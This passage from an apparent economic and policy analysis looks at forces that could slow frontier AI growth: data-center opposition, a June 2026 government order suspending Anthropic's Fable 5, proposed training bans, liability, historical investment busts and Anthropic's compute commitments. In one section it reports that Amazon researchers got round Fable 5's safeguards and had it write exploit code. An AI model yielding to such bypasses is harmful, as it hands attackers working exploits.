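Electricity shortages also reduce the effect of local refusals to host data centers. EconoTimes cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data centers could be short of 32 gigawatts of power by 2028. If a project could not have gotten electricity anyway, a town's refusal does not reduce compute. Statewide bans are a greater threat to AI's growth than local ones because they remove many alternative sites at once, including those with power.

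### Withdrawing a model that is already on sale

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could get a frontier model off the market within hours. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. The main events were as follows:

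1. On June 9, Anthropic released both models. It had told the government about the date in advance, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
2. On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.
3. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Users lost access that night.
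4. On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again.
5. On June 30, it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, about 19 days after shutting it off.

The government's order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely, but the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

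Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, also told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to the research. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

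The direct cost was small. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, or about $129 million a day, so losing all revenue for 19 days would have cost about $2.4 billion. The actual loss must have been far lower, because the company's other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 was only three days old.

The episode matters more as a precedent. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". More models will cross that threshold as they improve, which makes the loop damping. The Commerce Department can also reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its security and reporting commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's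 request.

Government reviews of new models will do little to slow the labs if they stay short. A presidential order signed in June set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If each model reached customers a month late, and revenue doubled every year as models improved, revenue at any moment would be about 6% lower than without the reviews. The delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a lab can train its next model while it waits.

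A longer ban, of a year or more, would deprive the lab of the revenue it needs to persuade lenders to finance its next data center. The lab could still use the model in its own research and run experiments on the chips that had served customers, which could even speed up research for a while. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted research as well as sales.

### Limiting research, and suing for damages

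Limits on training would slow capability gains most directly, because they would apply even to labs with plenty of money and chips. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

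The narrower bill could matter more than its scope suggests, because it is the only one of these measures aimed at software-only acceleration, which no lender or town could prevent. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can see a data center but would struggle to tell whether a lab's engineers or its models had developed a better training method.

Liability restrains AI companies more slowly. In 2025, about a year after being sued, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was very large for a copyright case, but it was less than 2% of what Anthropic later raised by selling shares. Damages would have to be tens of times larger to limit its compute. They could affect releases sooner if insurers refused to cover a model, or if lenders worried that a court might bankrupt the AI company renting a data center.

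Congress can limit an industry's liability for accidents if it wants the industry to grow. In 1957 it capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because they were reluctant to build reactors without a cap.

### What the opponents object to

Backlash is a damping loop only if AI causes it. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills and pollution. In Fortune's June report, a resident complained that customers would have to pay for a developer's grid improvements. In Texas, a campaigner told Ruddock that rural voters resented tax breaks for data centers while their schools were closing.

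Concerns about lost jobs and dangerous models barely appear in these accounts. Most of the complaints stem from the buildings AI needs, and people might object in much the same way to an aluminum smelter. This feedback loop therefore depends on how much the industry builds and hardly at all on how capable the models are. A lab that improved its models through better algorithms alone would provoke no extra opposition of this kind.

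Some of the anger would exist without AI. Fuel prices, storm damage and old power lines also raise electricity bills, and voters may blame data centers for increases that would have happened anyway. Dislike of large technology companies and tax breaks predates the AI boom. The election results are of little use in separating these causes. Texas, Ohio and Georgia all changed party control, but a Daily Yonder analysis mentioned on McLaren's page found that local data centers had mixed effects on rural votes.

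The June withdrawal, by contrast, happened because a few officials were worried about what a model could do, with no ballot or public campaign behind them. The millions of voters who affected AI policy did so over data center construction. If AI began to eliminate jobs on the scale that CitriniResearch imagined, voters might start to object to AI's capabilities too, and banning a data center in their own county would then do little to satisfy them.

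### Did the elections frighten investors?

AI shares had their worst day of the autumn on November 5, and many reports linked the fall to the elections. The timing makes this link less certain, because newspapers had published the ballot results by November 4 and investors had a full day of trading to react before the fall. They may have needed that day to work out what the results meant, but stock markets usually respond to election news within hours.

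Lenders had become cautious weeks before the elections. Banks reportedly tightened their terms further after the vote, so the elections may have made borrowing even harder. But investors had also begun to worry about OpenAI's revenue by then, and nobody has separated the two effects.

A small political risk could explain all of the 1.18-point increase in data-center spreads over the autumn, but so could a small doubt about whether the tenant will pay, so the size of the increase doesn't show what caused it either. If lenders expect to recover 60% of what they are owed when politics stops a project, a 3% yearly chance of that happening would cost them an average of 1.2% of the loan a year, about the same as the increase.

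Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing similar projects in different places. If politics is the cause, loans to unfinished projects in states such as Texas should have become more expensive than loans to unfinished projects elsewhere with the same tenant. Loans to finished data centers should have been affected less, and the owners of those data centers might gain, because a shortage of new sites would let them charge higher rents. Brill had already noticed investors asking for finished buildings, which fits the political explanation but also ordinary caution about construction.

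AI companies could still raise large sums in the weeks after the vote, so if political opposition affects financing, it will probably affect individual projects first. A lender that has seen a town cancel one site may refuse to fund the next one until all its permits are in place, which would delay construction by months even if the interest rate stayed the same.

### What pushes the other way

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium on new data centers, according to an article listed on McLaren's page. Senator Ed Markey joked to Stanciuc's outlet about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive. Hearings could embarrass the labs and uncover useful evidence, but they don't reduce the labs' supply of chips.

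Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto by President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, so a federal ban that he opposes is unlikely before then. But a veto can't stop a county from changing its zoning rules or a governor from signing a moratorium. It also doesn't protect against action by the president's own officials, who acted on Amazon's warning in less than two days in June.

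Rivalry with China is a strong argument against refusing sites or limiting training, because either could let Chinese developers catch up, but it is also an argument for controlling who can use a model. Sobhan reports that the administration justified its tough approach partly by the risk that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse American models. Officials who want US labs to build as fast as possible may therefore still restrict what those labs sell.

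The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups favoring AI safety did well. Money may influence lawmakers considering a complicated bill more than it influences residents who have seen the plans for a nearby site.

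Economic growth gives politicians a further reason not to restrict AI. The four largest hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 equals a little over 2% of US output. Its contribution to growth is smaller than that, because the companies import many of their chips and build some data centers abroad. Still, if a national moratorium halved this spending, the economy would slow noticeably within a year, and the politicians who had voted for it would have to defend their decision. A single county takes no such risk, which may be one reason local governments have acted first.

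### What happened to nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of an energy technology that public opposition stopped. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, but only a handful in 1975. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and they placed no new orders for almost thirty years starting in 1979.

The best-known accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979. Reactor orders had collapsed four years earlier, so the accident can't have caused the collapse, although it made recovery much harder.

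Weak demand explains a large part of the early fall. Americans' electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to between 2% and 3% after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility that expected ten more years of 7% growth would have planned to double its output. At 2.5% growth, it needed only 28% more, so roughly 70% of the new power stations it had planned were unnecessary. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which opposition to nuclear power can't explain.

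Regulation hurt nuclear power mainly by raising costs. Regulators changed safety rules while reactors were under construction, so builders had to tear out and redo finished work. Construction times stretched from around six years to ten or more, just as interest rates rose. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest at the start of a project would owe $2 billion after six years and $3.9 billion after twelve. At 5%, it would owe $1.8 billion after twelve years, so the rules and interest rates together did far more harm than either would have alone.

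France also had slower growth in electricity demand after 1973, but it built more than fifty reactors. One state-owned utility ordered them in large batches of the same design, the government supported the borrowing, and local opponents had few ways to intervene. Slower demand growth was therefore not enough to stop a government determined to build. In the US, private utilities needed lenders, state regulators and local officials to agree, and each had more reason to refuse once the power was no longer needed.

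Local refusal could stop an AI project even after it is built. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham nuclear plant. The county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the state and the utility agreed to close the finished plant before it had sold any electricity commercially. A similar refusal would frighten lenders to AI projects much more than the cancellation of an early proposal.

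Yet nuclear output more than doubled during the 1980s, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started. Compute would also keep growing after a political defeat, as companies finished the data centers under construction. That growth would end sooner, since a data center takes one or two years to build and a reactor takes about ten, so opponents of AI would see results faster than opponents of nuclear power did. But data centers are also easier to relocate than reactors, because a model can serve customers from another state or country.

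The biggest difference so far between nuclear reactors and AI data centers is demand. Utilities gave up reactors they no longer needed, while AI companies are still short of compute and will pay to replace a site they lose. If AI revenue stalled, developers would have less reason to fight for a site and lenders would have less reason to wait for a permit, so the same local opposition could stop much more capacity than it does now.

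## What happened to earlier technologies when investment collapsed?

US utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors once they no longer needed the power. Railways, telecommunications, computer chips and AI research have also lost much of their funding within a few years, mostly after results fell short of what their funders expected. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the booms in canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and dotcom companies each attracted more capital than profits could justify and ended with falling investment and a recession.

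Railways, telecommunications and chips kept spreading and improving after investors lost their money, but AI research shrank when its sponsors stopped funding it. In the table, GDP is an economy's total yearly output, and the investment figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| | British railways | US telecom and internet | Computer chips | AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak investment | 7.3% of British GDP (1847) | 1.2% of US GDP (2000) | 0.14% of world GDP (2000, equipment only) | Under 0.01% of US GDP |
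| Fall in share prices | 64% (1845–49) | Nearly 80% for the Nasdaq (2000–02) | Over 80% (2000–02) | Few listed companies |
| Fall in investment | 78% (1847–52) | 52% (2000–03) | About 60% (2000–02) | Some programs ended; total unknown |
| When investment recovered | 1860s | Not by 2023 | 2017 | After about ten years, then longer |
| Capacity | Track length up 68% in three years | Traffic kept doubling each year | Record chip sales by 2004 | Research groups shrank or closed |
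| Technical progress | Continued | Continued | Roughly on schedule | Slowed in some fields |

AI spending is already large by these standards. In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) published an estimate that AI investment had reached 1.2% of US GDP, compared with 1% for telecom at its peak. The four largest hyperscalers alone now spend a little over 2% of GDP, but that is less than a third of the share Britain put into railways in 1847.

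### Railways kept opening after the crash

British railway shares peaked in August 1845. Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles of new line the following year, and construction spending rose until 1847. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that investors put £44 million into railways that year, more than twice Britain's military spending. In 1850 Parliament approved only 8 miles, but companies still spent £13 million, as much as in 1845. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm by then, but an abandoned line would earn nothing, so it made sense to finish it even for a small return.

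Railway shares had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames overbuilding more than fraud. Promoters had promised to build lines for about £20,000 a mile, but the real cost was 50% to 100% higher. Between 1845 and 1850 the network grew 2.7-fold while its revenue only doubled, so each mile earned almost a quarter less. Despite shareholders' losses, the public used the larger network, and Odlyzko told Tech Brew (2025) that "traffic kept growing" after the collapse. Engineers also kept improving the technology, and laid the first steel rails at Derby in 1857.

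Technologies often succeed while their investors lose money. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that US companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Because of competition, the rest went mostly to consumers.

Historians disagree about whether the railway investors were irrational. Odlyzko thinks they ignored good evidence that traffic would be too low. Campbell's *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (2010) compared about 40 companies in each of 417 weeks and found that railway shares were no more expensive than other shares, after allowing for dividends, later dividend growth and risk. But investors in 1845 could not know how dividends would grow later. Campbell also studied only established railways, so his result is weak evidence about the prices people paid for shares in new lines.

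Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* found that very few investors were naive, and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced people. This weakens the argument that hyperscalers must be right to spend so much because they know the AI business well.

The new lines were also less useful than their mileage suggests. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the mania left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Promoters had often proposed several rival lines for the same route.

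Quinn also thinks that a bust does limited damage when banks stay out of the boom, as they did in the 1840s. Britain did fall into a depression, but a potato blight and a bad harvest had already weakened the economy. American railroads borrowed heavily in the 1870s, and EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how their bankruptcies brought down one of New York's biggest banks. The slump that followed was the longest in American history, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. The AI boom looks more like the American case in this respect, since the Federal Reserve has found that banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI.

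### Telecom companies built far more than anyone could use

The telecom boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation made demand very hard to forecast (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*). Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, a rate that would have produced 65,536-fold growth in four years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, and in 1997 it used only a tenth of the long-distance network's bandwidth.

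The shares and growth rates in the next table come from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. The last column is each share multiplied by four years of growth.

| Kind of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size by end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private business networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
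| **Total** | **100%** | | **399** |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies laid five times as much fiber-optic cable, and better equipment let each fiber carry up to 100 times as much data. Potential capacity grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand. In June 2001 only 5% of the fiber in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News.

Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, failed even though it correctly forecast that traffic would double every year. The company had also assumed that rivals would have trouble getting cable, ships and permits. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, says that this assumption was wrong, and that competitors who expected much faster growth flooded the market.

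Share prices began to fall in March 2000, and makers of communications equipment had lost 86% of their value by September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. Investment fell later. Broadband providers' capital spending was $118 billion in 2000 and $112 billion in 2001, then dropped to $72 billion in 2002 and $57 billion in 2003, close to its 1996 level, according to their trade body, USTelecom. Like the railway companies, telecom companies kept spending for a year or two after their shares peaked. The hyperscalers' plans in late 2026 are weak evidence that AI investment will survive the fall in AI shares, because spending had not yet fallen much at the same stage of either earlier bust.

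Investment never fully recovered. US broadband providers spent $95 billion in 2023, less than in 2000 even before adjusting for inflation, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). Yet internet use grew enormously in those two decades. Much of the network survived its owners' bankruptcies. Caslon, an Australian website, explains that failed American companies typically canceled their old shares and gave bondholders new ones, worth a fraction of what they were owed. The new owners had less debt to repay and could charge less for use of the same cables.

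The internet's later growth relied only partly on that idle fiber. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports an estimate by the phone company Qwest that putting a fiber into service cost one to two times as much as laying it, so using idle fiber saved between a third and a half of the cost of new capacity. Odlyzko's impression, which he hoped people with company data would check, is that much of the fiber from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fiber came along. The pipes that held the fiber stayed useful longer. Companies had often buried four and pulled fiber through only one, and some later ran the newer fiber through the empty ones.

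### New chips kept arriving

The chip industry's slump was quicker. World sales fell by 32%, from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, then reached a new record of $213 billion in 2004, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor sales hit record $213 billion*. By February 2001, Intel's shares had lost more than half their value in six months, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported.

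Chipmakers nearly doubled their spending on equipment in 2000, from $25 billion to $48 billion. A speaker quoted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) thought much of this spending was excessive, especially at foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Spending was forecast to fall to $31 billion in 2001, and it kept falling, to about $20 billion in 2002. It did not pass its 2000 record until 2017.

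The slump hardly delayed new generations of chips. Engineers name each generation after a length in nanometers, which shrinks as they fit more transistors on a chip. Intel introduced a new generation about every two years: 180 nanometers in 1999, 130 in 2001, 90 in early 2004, 65 in early 2006 and 45 in late 2007. The 90-nanometer chips took a few months longer than usual, and the slump may or may not have been the reason.

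Intel kept spending around $4 billion a year on research, and it increased its capital spending in 2001 even as its revenue fell by a fifth. It was still profitable, and it would have lost customers if a rival had reached the next generation of chips first. Much of the industry's cut was to factories that would have made more of the existing kinds of chips. This is an encouraging precedent for a rich AI developer such as Alphabet, which could cut back on serving customers before research.

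### AI research shrank when its sponsors left

*When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions two earlier AI busts, in the 1970s and 1980s, which researchers call AI winters. Most of the money had come from a few government agencies, so a small number of officials could end a research program.

The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the government's Science Research Council in 1973 and concluded that it had fallen far short of its promises. The British government then supported AI research at only a few universities. In the US, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had been spending about $3 million a year on speech recognition research. In 1976 a system called Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the program's main target by recognizing sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA still declined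 to fund the next stage because the system was too slow and limited to be practical. It did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until the 1980s.

By then AI funding had resumed. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists, and often ran them on expensive computers called Lisp machines. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, or about 0.002% of US GDP a year. Only part of that went to AI. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them, and a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

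AI research shrank because its sponsors had mainly been paying for people. A bankrupt railway still has its track, but when a research group loses its grant, its members take other jobs. Their published ideas survive, but someone else has to fund further work on them.

Some progress continued through the downturns. Backpropagation, the method researchers still use to train neural networks, became widely known in 1986, just before the second AI winter. By 1989, a team at Bell Labs, funded by the phone company AT&T, was using it to read handwritten postal codes. AI researchers also benefited from faster chips that other customers had paid for, and the neural networks that revived the field in 2012 ran on chips designed for video games. Researchers might not get the same help in a new AI winter, because AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips.

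### Asset life is the main difference

Railway track and fiber-optic cable can last for decades, but newer AI chips displace old ones within a few years. Heavy use also wears AI chips out quickly, according to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article. How much the chips' short lifespan matters depends on how long the slump lasts.

Suppose AI builders have been doubling their compute purchases every year, and each chip lasts five years. Then they cut their purchases and keep them at the lower level. A 50% cut is close to what happened in telecom, and an 80% cut is close to what happened to railways. The table compares the total compute in use with the stock of an asset that lasts fifty years, such as railway lines.

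| | At the crash | 1 year later | 3 years later | 5 years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases cut by half, chips | 100 | 123 | 155 | 129 |
| Purchases cut by half, long-lived asset | 100 | 125 | 175 | 225 |
| Purchases cut by 80%, chips | 100 | 107 | 108 | 52 |
| Purchases cut by 80%, long-lived asset | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 |

For the first three years, the chips' short life makes a modest difference, because the industry has been growing so fast that most of its chips are nearly new. Then the many chips bought in the last boom years wear out at almost the same time. After an 80% cut, total compute stays roughly flat for three years and falls by half over the next two. If compute had kept doubling each year, it would have reached 800 after three years and 3,200 after five, so even the milder cut would leave the industry far below its earlier trend.

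The decline would probably be gentler than this. A given amount of money buys more compute each year, so a 50% cut in spending would reduce compute purchases by less than half. Owners who couldn't afford new chips would also run their old ones longer. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, about a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on the building and its power supply, which could still be useful when new equipment arrives, like the telecom companies' empty pipes.

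Chip sales recovered in four years, but railway and telecom investment took far longer to recover. If AI investment stayed low for as long as telecom investment did, the industry would have to replace all its chips several times out of a much smaller budget. Railway companies in the 1850s, by contrast, could invest little and still run a growing network.

Specialized equipment is also hard to sell in a slump. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing to dominate the AI market and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and companies with more debt lose more when they have to sell AI hardware that few others want. These results depend on assuming that a few winners take most of the market, and they warn of what could happen but are not evidence from past busts.

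### Idle capacity and steady profits

Internet traffic could keep doubling after 2001 because the network had so much spare capacity. AI companies have no comparable reserve. A slump would free some chips for researchers, but these could support only limited growth, and better models have so far required much more compute. The next generation of models might arrive late even as people kept finding new uses for existing ones, as they did for the internet.

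AI's largest builders are in much better financial shape than the companies that failed in 2001. Telecom companies owed an estimated $500 billion, according to PBS, and many of the newer ones had no profitable business to support them. Alphabet still pays for most of its capital spending itself. In the earlier estimate for 2027, AI spending would fall by 22% if all outside funding disappeared, much less than railway and telecom investment fell.

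However, that estimate assumes the hyperscalers would keep spending all the cash they earn, which they might not want to do. Telecom's total revenue was still rising during the crash, as Odlyzko points out, but the industry halved its investment because it already had more capacity than it could sell. Profits would let the hyperscalers keep investing if lenders pulled back, but managers could still cut investment if they decided they had built enough. Neoclouds and labs that depend on outside money look more like the telecom companies that failed.

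### Limits of the comparison

Railways, the internet and computer chips are famous partly because they succeeded, so using them as examples makes recovery look more likely than it is. Canals also had an investment boom, but EconoFact notes that railroads later made them redundant. Investors did not return to canals after that. AI's winters look temporary only because AI later worked, and someone writing in 1990 could reasonably have concluded that the idea had failed.

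A crash does not prove that the investment was foolish. British investors rushed to build railways in the 1830s, and their spending peaked at 2% of GDP in 1839, a similar share to AI's today. It then fell by more than half, but passed its old peak in 1845. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) concludes that the 1830s lines were profitable for their investors. The low investment of the early 1840s was a poor guide to how much railway building would follow.

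The telecom and chip busts were part of the same downturn, so these two of the four cases don't provide independent evidence about how long a recovery takes. The railway case involves private investment in one country, while the AI winters were mostly cuts to government research. Odlyzko is skeptical of comparisons between railways and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

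The cases are least useful for judging whether AI could cut off its own funding by succeeding too well. In all four, investment collapsed because results disappointed investors. Railways ruined some older businesses, but these were too small to threaten railway finance. Britain's canal network was worth about £18 million in the early 1840s, less than five months of railway investment at its peak. AI could reduce the income of entire professions and their employers, and none of these earlier technologies did that quickly enough to show how lenders would react.

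## What would keep frontier development going after a funding collapse?

AI builders would keep receiving new chips for a year or more after lenders and shareholders stopped funding new projects, because they have already contracted to buy so many. If all new outside money stopped in January 2027, as in the earlier estimate, frontier development over the next three years would depend on those contracts and on how much compute the surviving companies could buy with their own income or take over from others.

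### What the signed contracts would still deliver

Anthropic's case is the easiest to follow because it had to describe its contracts before it went public. It has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with half of the total due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

The payments due soonest are the most firmly committed. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), only $4.3 billion of that was for contracts that could still be ended or that depended on a condition, such as a supplier finding finance. The table combines Cape Fear's figures with those in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

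| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | The same, unless Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
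| Lambda (part) | $34.9 billion | Ends if Lambda fails to secure its building |

Existing loans would also keep funding new chips. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs release their money in stages, and would normally have to keep doing so unless the borrower broke the loan terms. Most data centers due to open in 2027 are already under construction. Compute would therefore probably grow at close to the planned rate for most of that year.

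The shortfall would appear in 2028. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and nearly all of that is due after September 2027. Anthropic also owns very little of the capacity it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies have to finance that capacity. Anthropic warned investors that if its partners lost their funding, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic could then lack data centers even if it had the money to rent them. By 2029, most of the capacity that builders had financed before funding stopped would have been delivered, and further growth would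 depend on the builders' own income.

SpaceX's chips are already running, so ending Anthropic's contract for them would only change who uses them. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and it might leave to save money, because compute costs more on short contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that such compute cost the company $5 billion in the third quarter and helped cause a $567 million operating loss. SpaceX might also want the chips back. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term.

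A short interruption in lending would hardly slow frontier development. AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). By November it was back up to $80 billion, on a different count, and the hyperscalers had not cut their plans.

### How long Anthropic could pay

Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, of which the company received $79.4 billion before fees and existing shareholders received the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). The company's cash, investments and share of the sale total about $211 billion, or three times what it owes for compute in the first year.

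Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. In June they were committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and they can usually cut their use with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A stall in revenue growth would therefore matter.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. Its costs other than compute, excluding a non-cash charge, ran at roughly $23 billion a year in the third quarter. If revenue stayed flat, it would have $58 billion a year for compute and would need to draw $12 billion from savings in the first year and, if the later payments were evenly spread, about $59 billion a year after that. Its money would then last until around the end of 2030. If revenue halved immediately, the money would run out in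 about the middle of 2029.

This rough calculation assumes that every supplier delivers and that Anthropic rents nothing beyond its commitments. But it suggests that a funding stop alone wouldn't close Anthropic within the first two years. A large loss of customers would be much more dangerous.

### Less spending can still buy more compute

Suppose builders have doubled their spending every year, and each dollar buys 35% more compute than the year before. They then buy 2 × 1.35 = 2.7 times as much compute each year as the year before.

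If builders' purchases have grown 2.7-fold a year and the latest year's purchases are 1 unit, the installed stock is 1 + 1/2.7 + 1/2.7² + …, or 1.59 units. If builders then hold spending flat, they buy 1.35 units the next year because each dollar buys 35% more, and the stock rises to 2.94 units, 1.85 times its previous size. If they halve spending, they buy 0.675 units and the stock still grows 1.4-fold.

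The example leaves out chip retirement. The second row uses the 26% rise in spending that builders had planned for 2027, and the fourth uses the 22% fall estimated earlier for a year without outside money. In the last three rows, spending changes once and then stays at the new level.

| Yearly spending | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Stock after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
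| Keeps doubling | 2.7× | 2.7× | 2.7× | 19.7× |
| Rises 26% a year | 2.07× | 1.88× | 1.80× | 7.0× |
| Freezes | 1.85× | 1.62× | 1.52× | 4.5× |
| Falls 22%, then stays flat | 1.66× | 1.54× | 1.47× | 3.8× |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.43× | 1.40× | 1.39× | 2.8× |

The assumptions are close to recent experience. The compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that performance per dollar has improved about 30% a year.

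If builders lost all outside money, after three years they would have a little over half the compute they had planned. The loss looks much larger against the table's first row, but to stay on that row the industry would have to spend about $8 trillion in 2029, which was never likely. The slowdown would also begin later than the table shows, because of orders already signed, and would eventually get worse as chips from the boom years wore out.

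### Taking over other companies' compute

Frontier labs could grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its later estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measure each lab's compute as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

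| Lab | Compute at end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. If they had taken over all the rest, they would have had 2.6 times as many, which is about one year of growth at the old pace. They could do this only once, and they could never get all the chips, because Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose the ads and posts people see, and that work pays for their AI research.

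The share of the world's compute that the labs could still take over is also shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. If the share held by all five labs grew at that rate in 2026, they now use about half of the total, and taking over the rest would at most double their compute.

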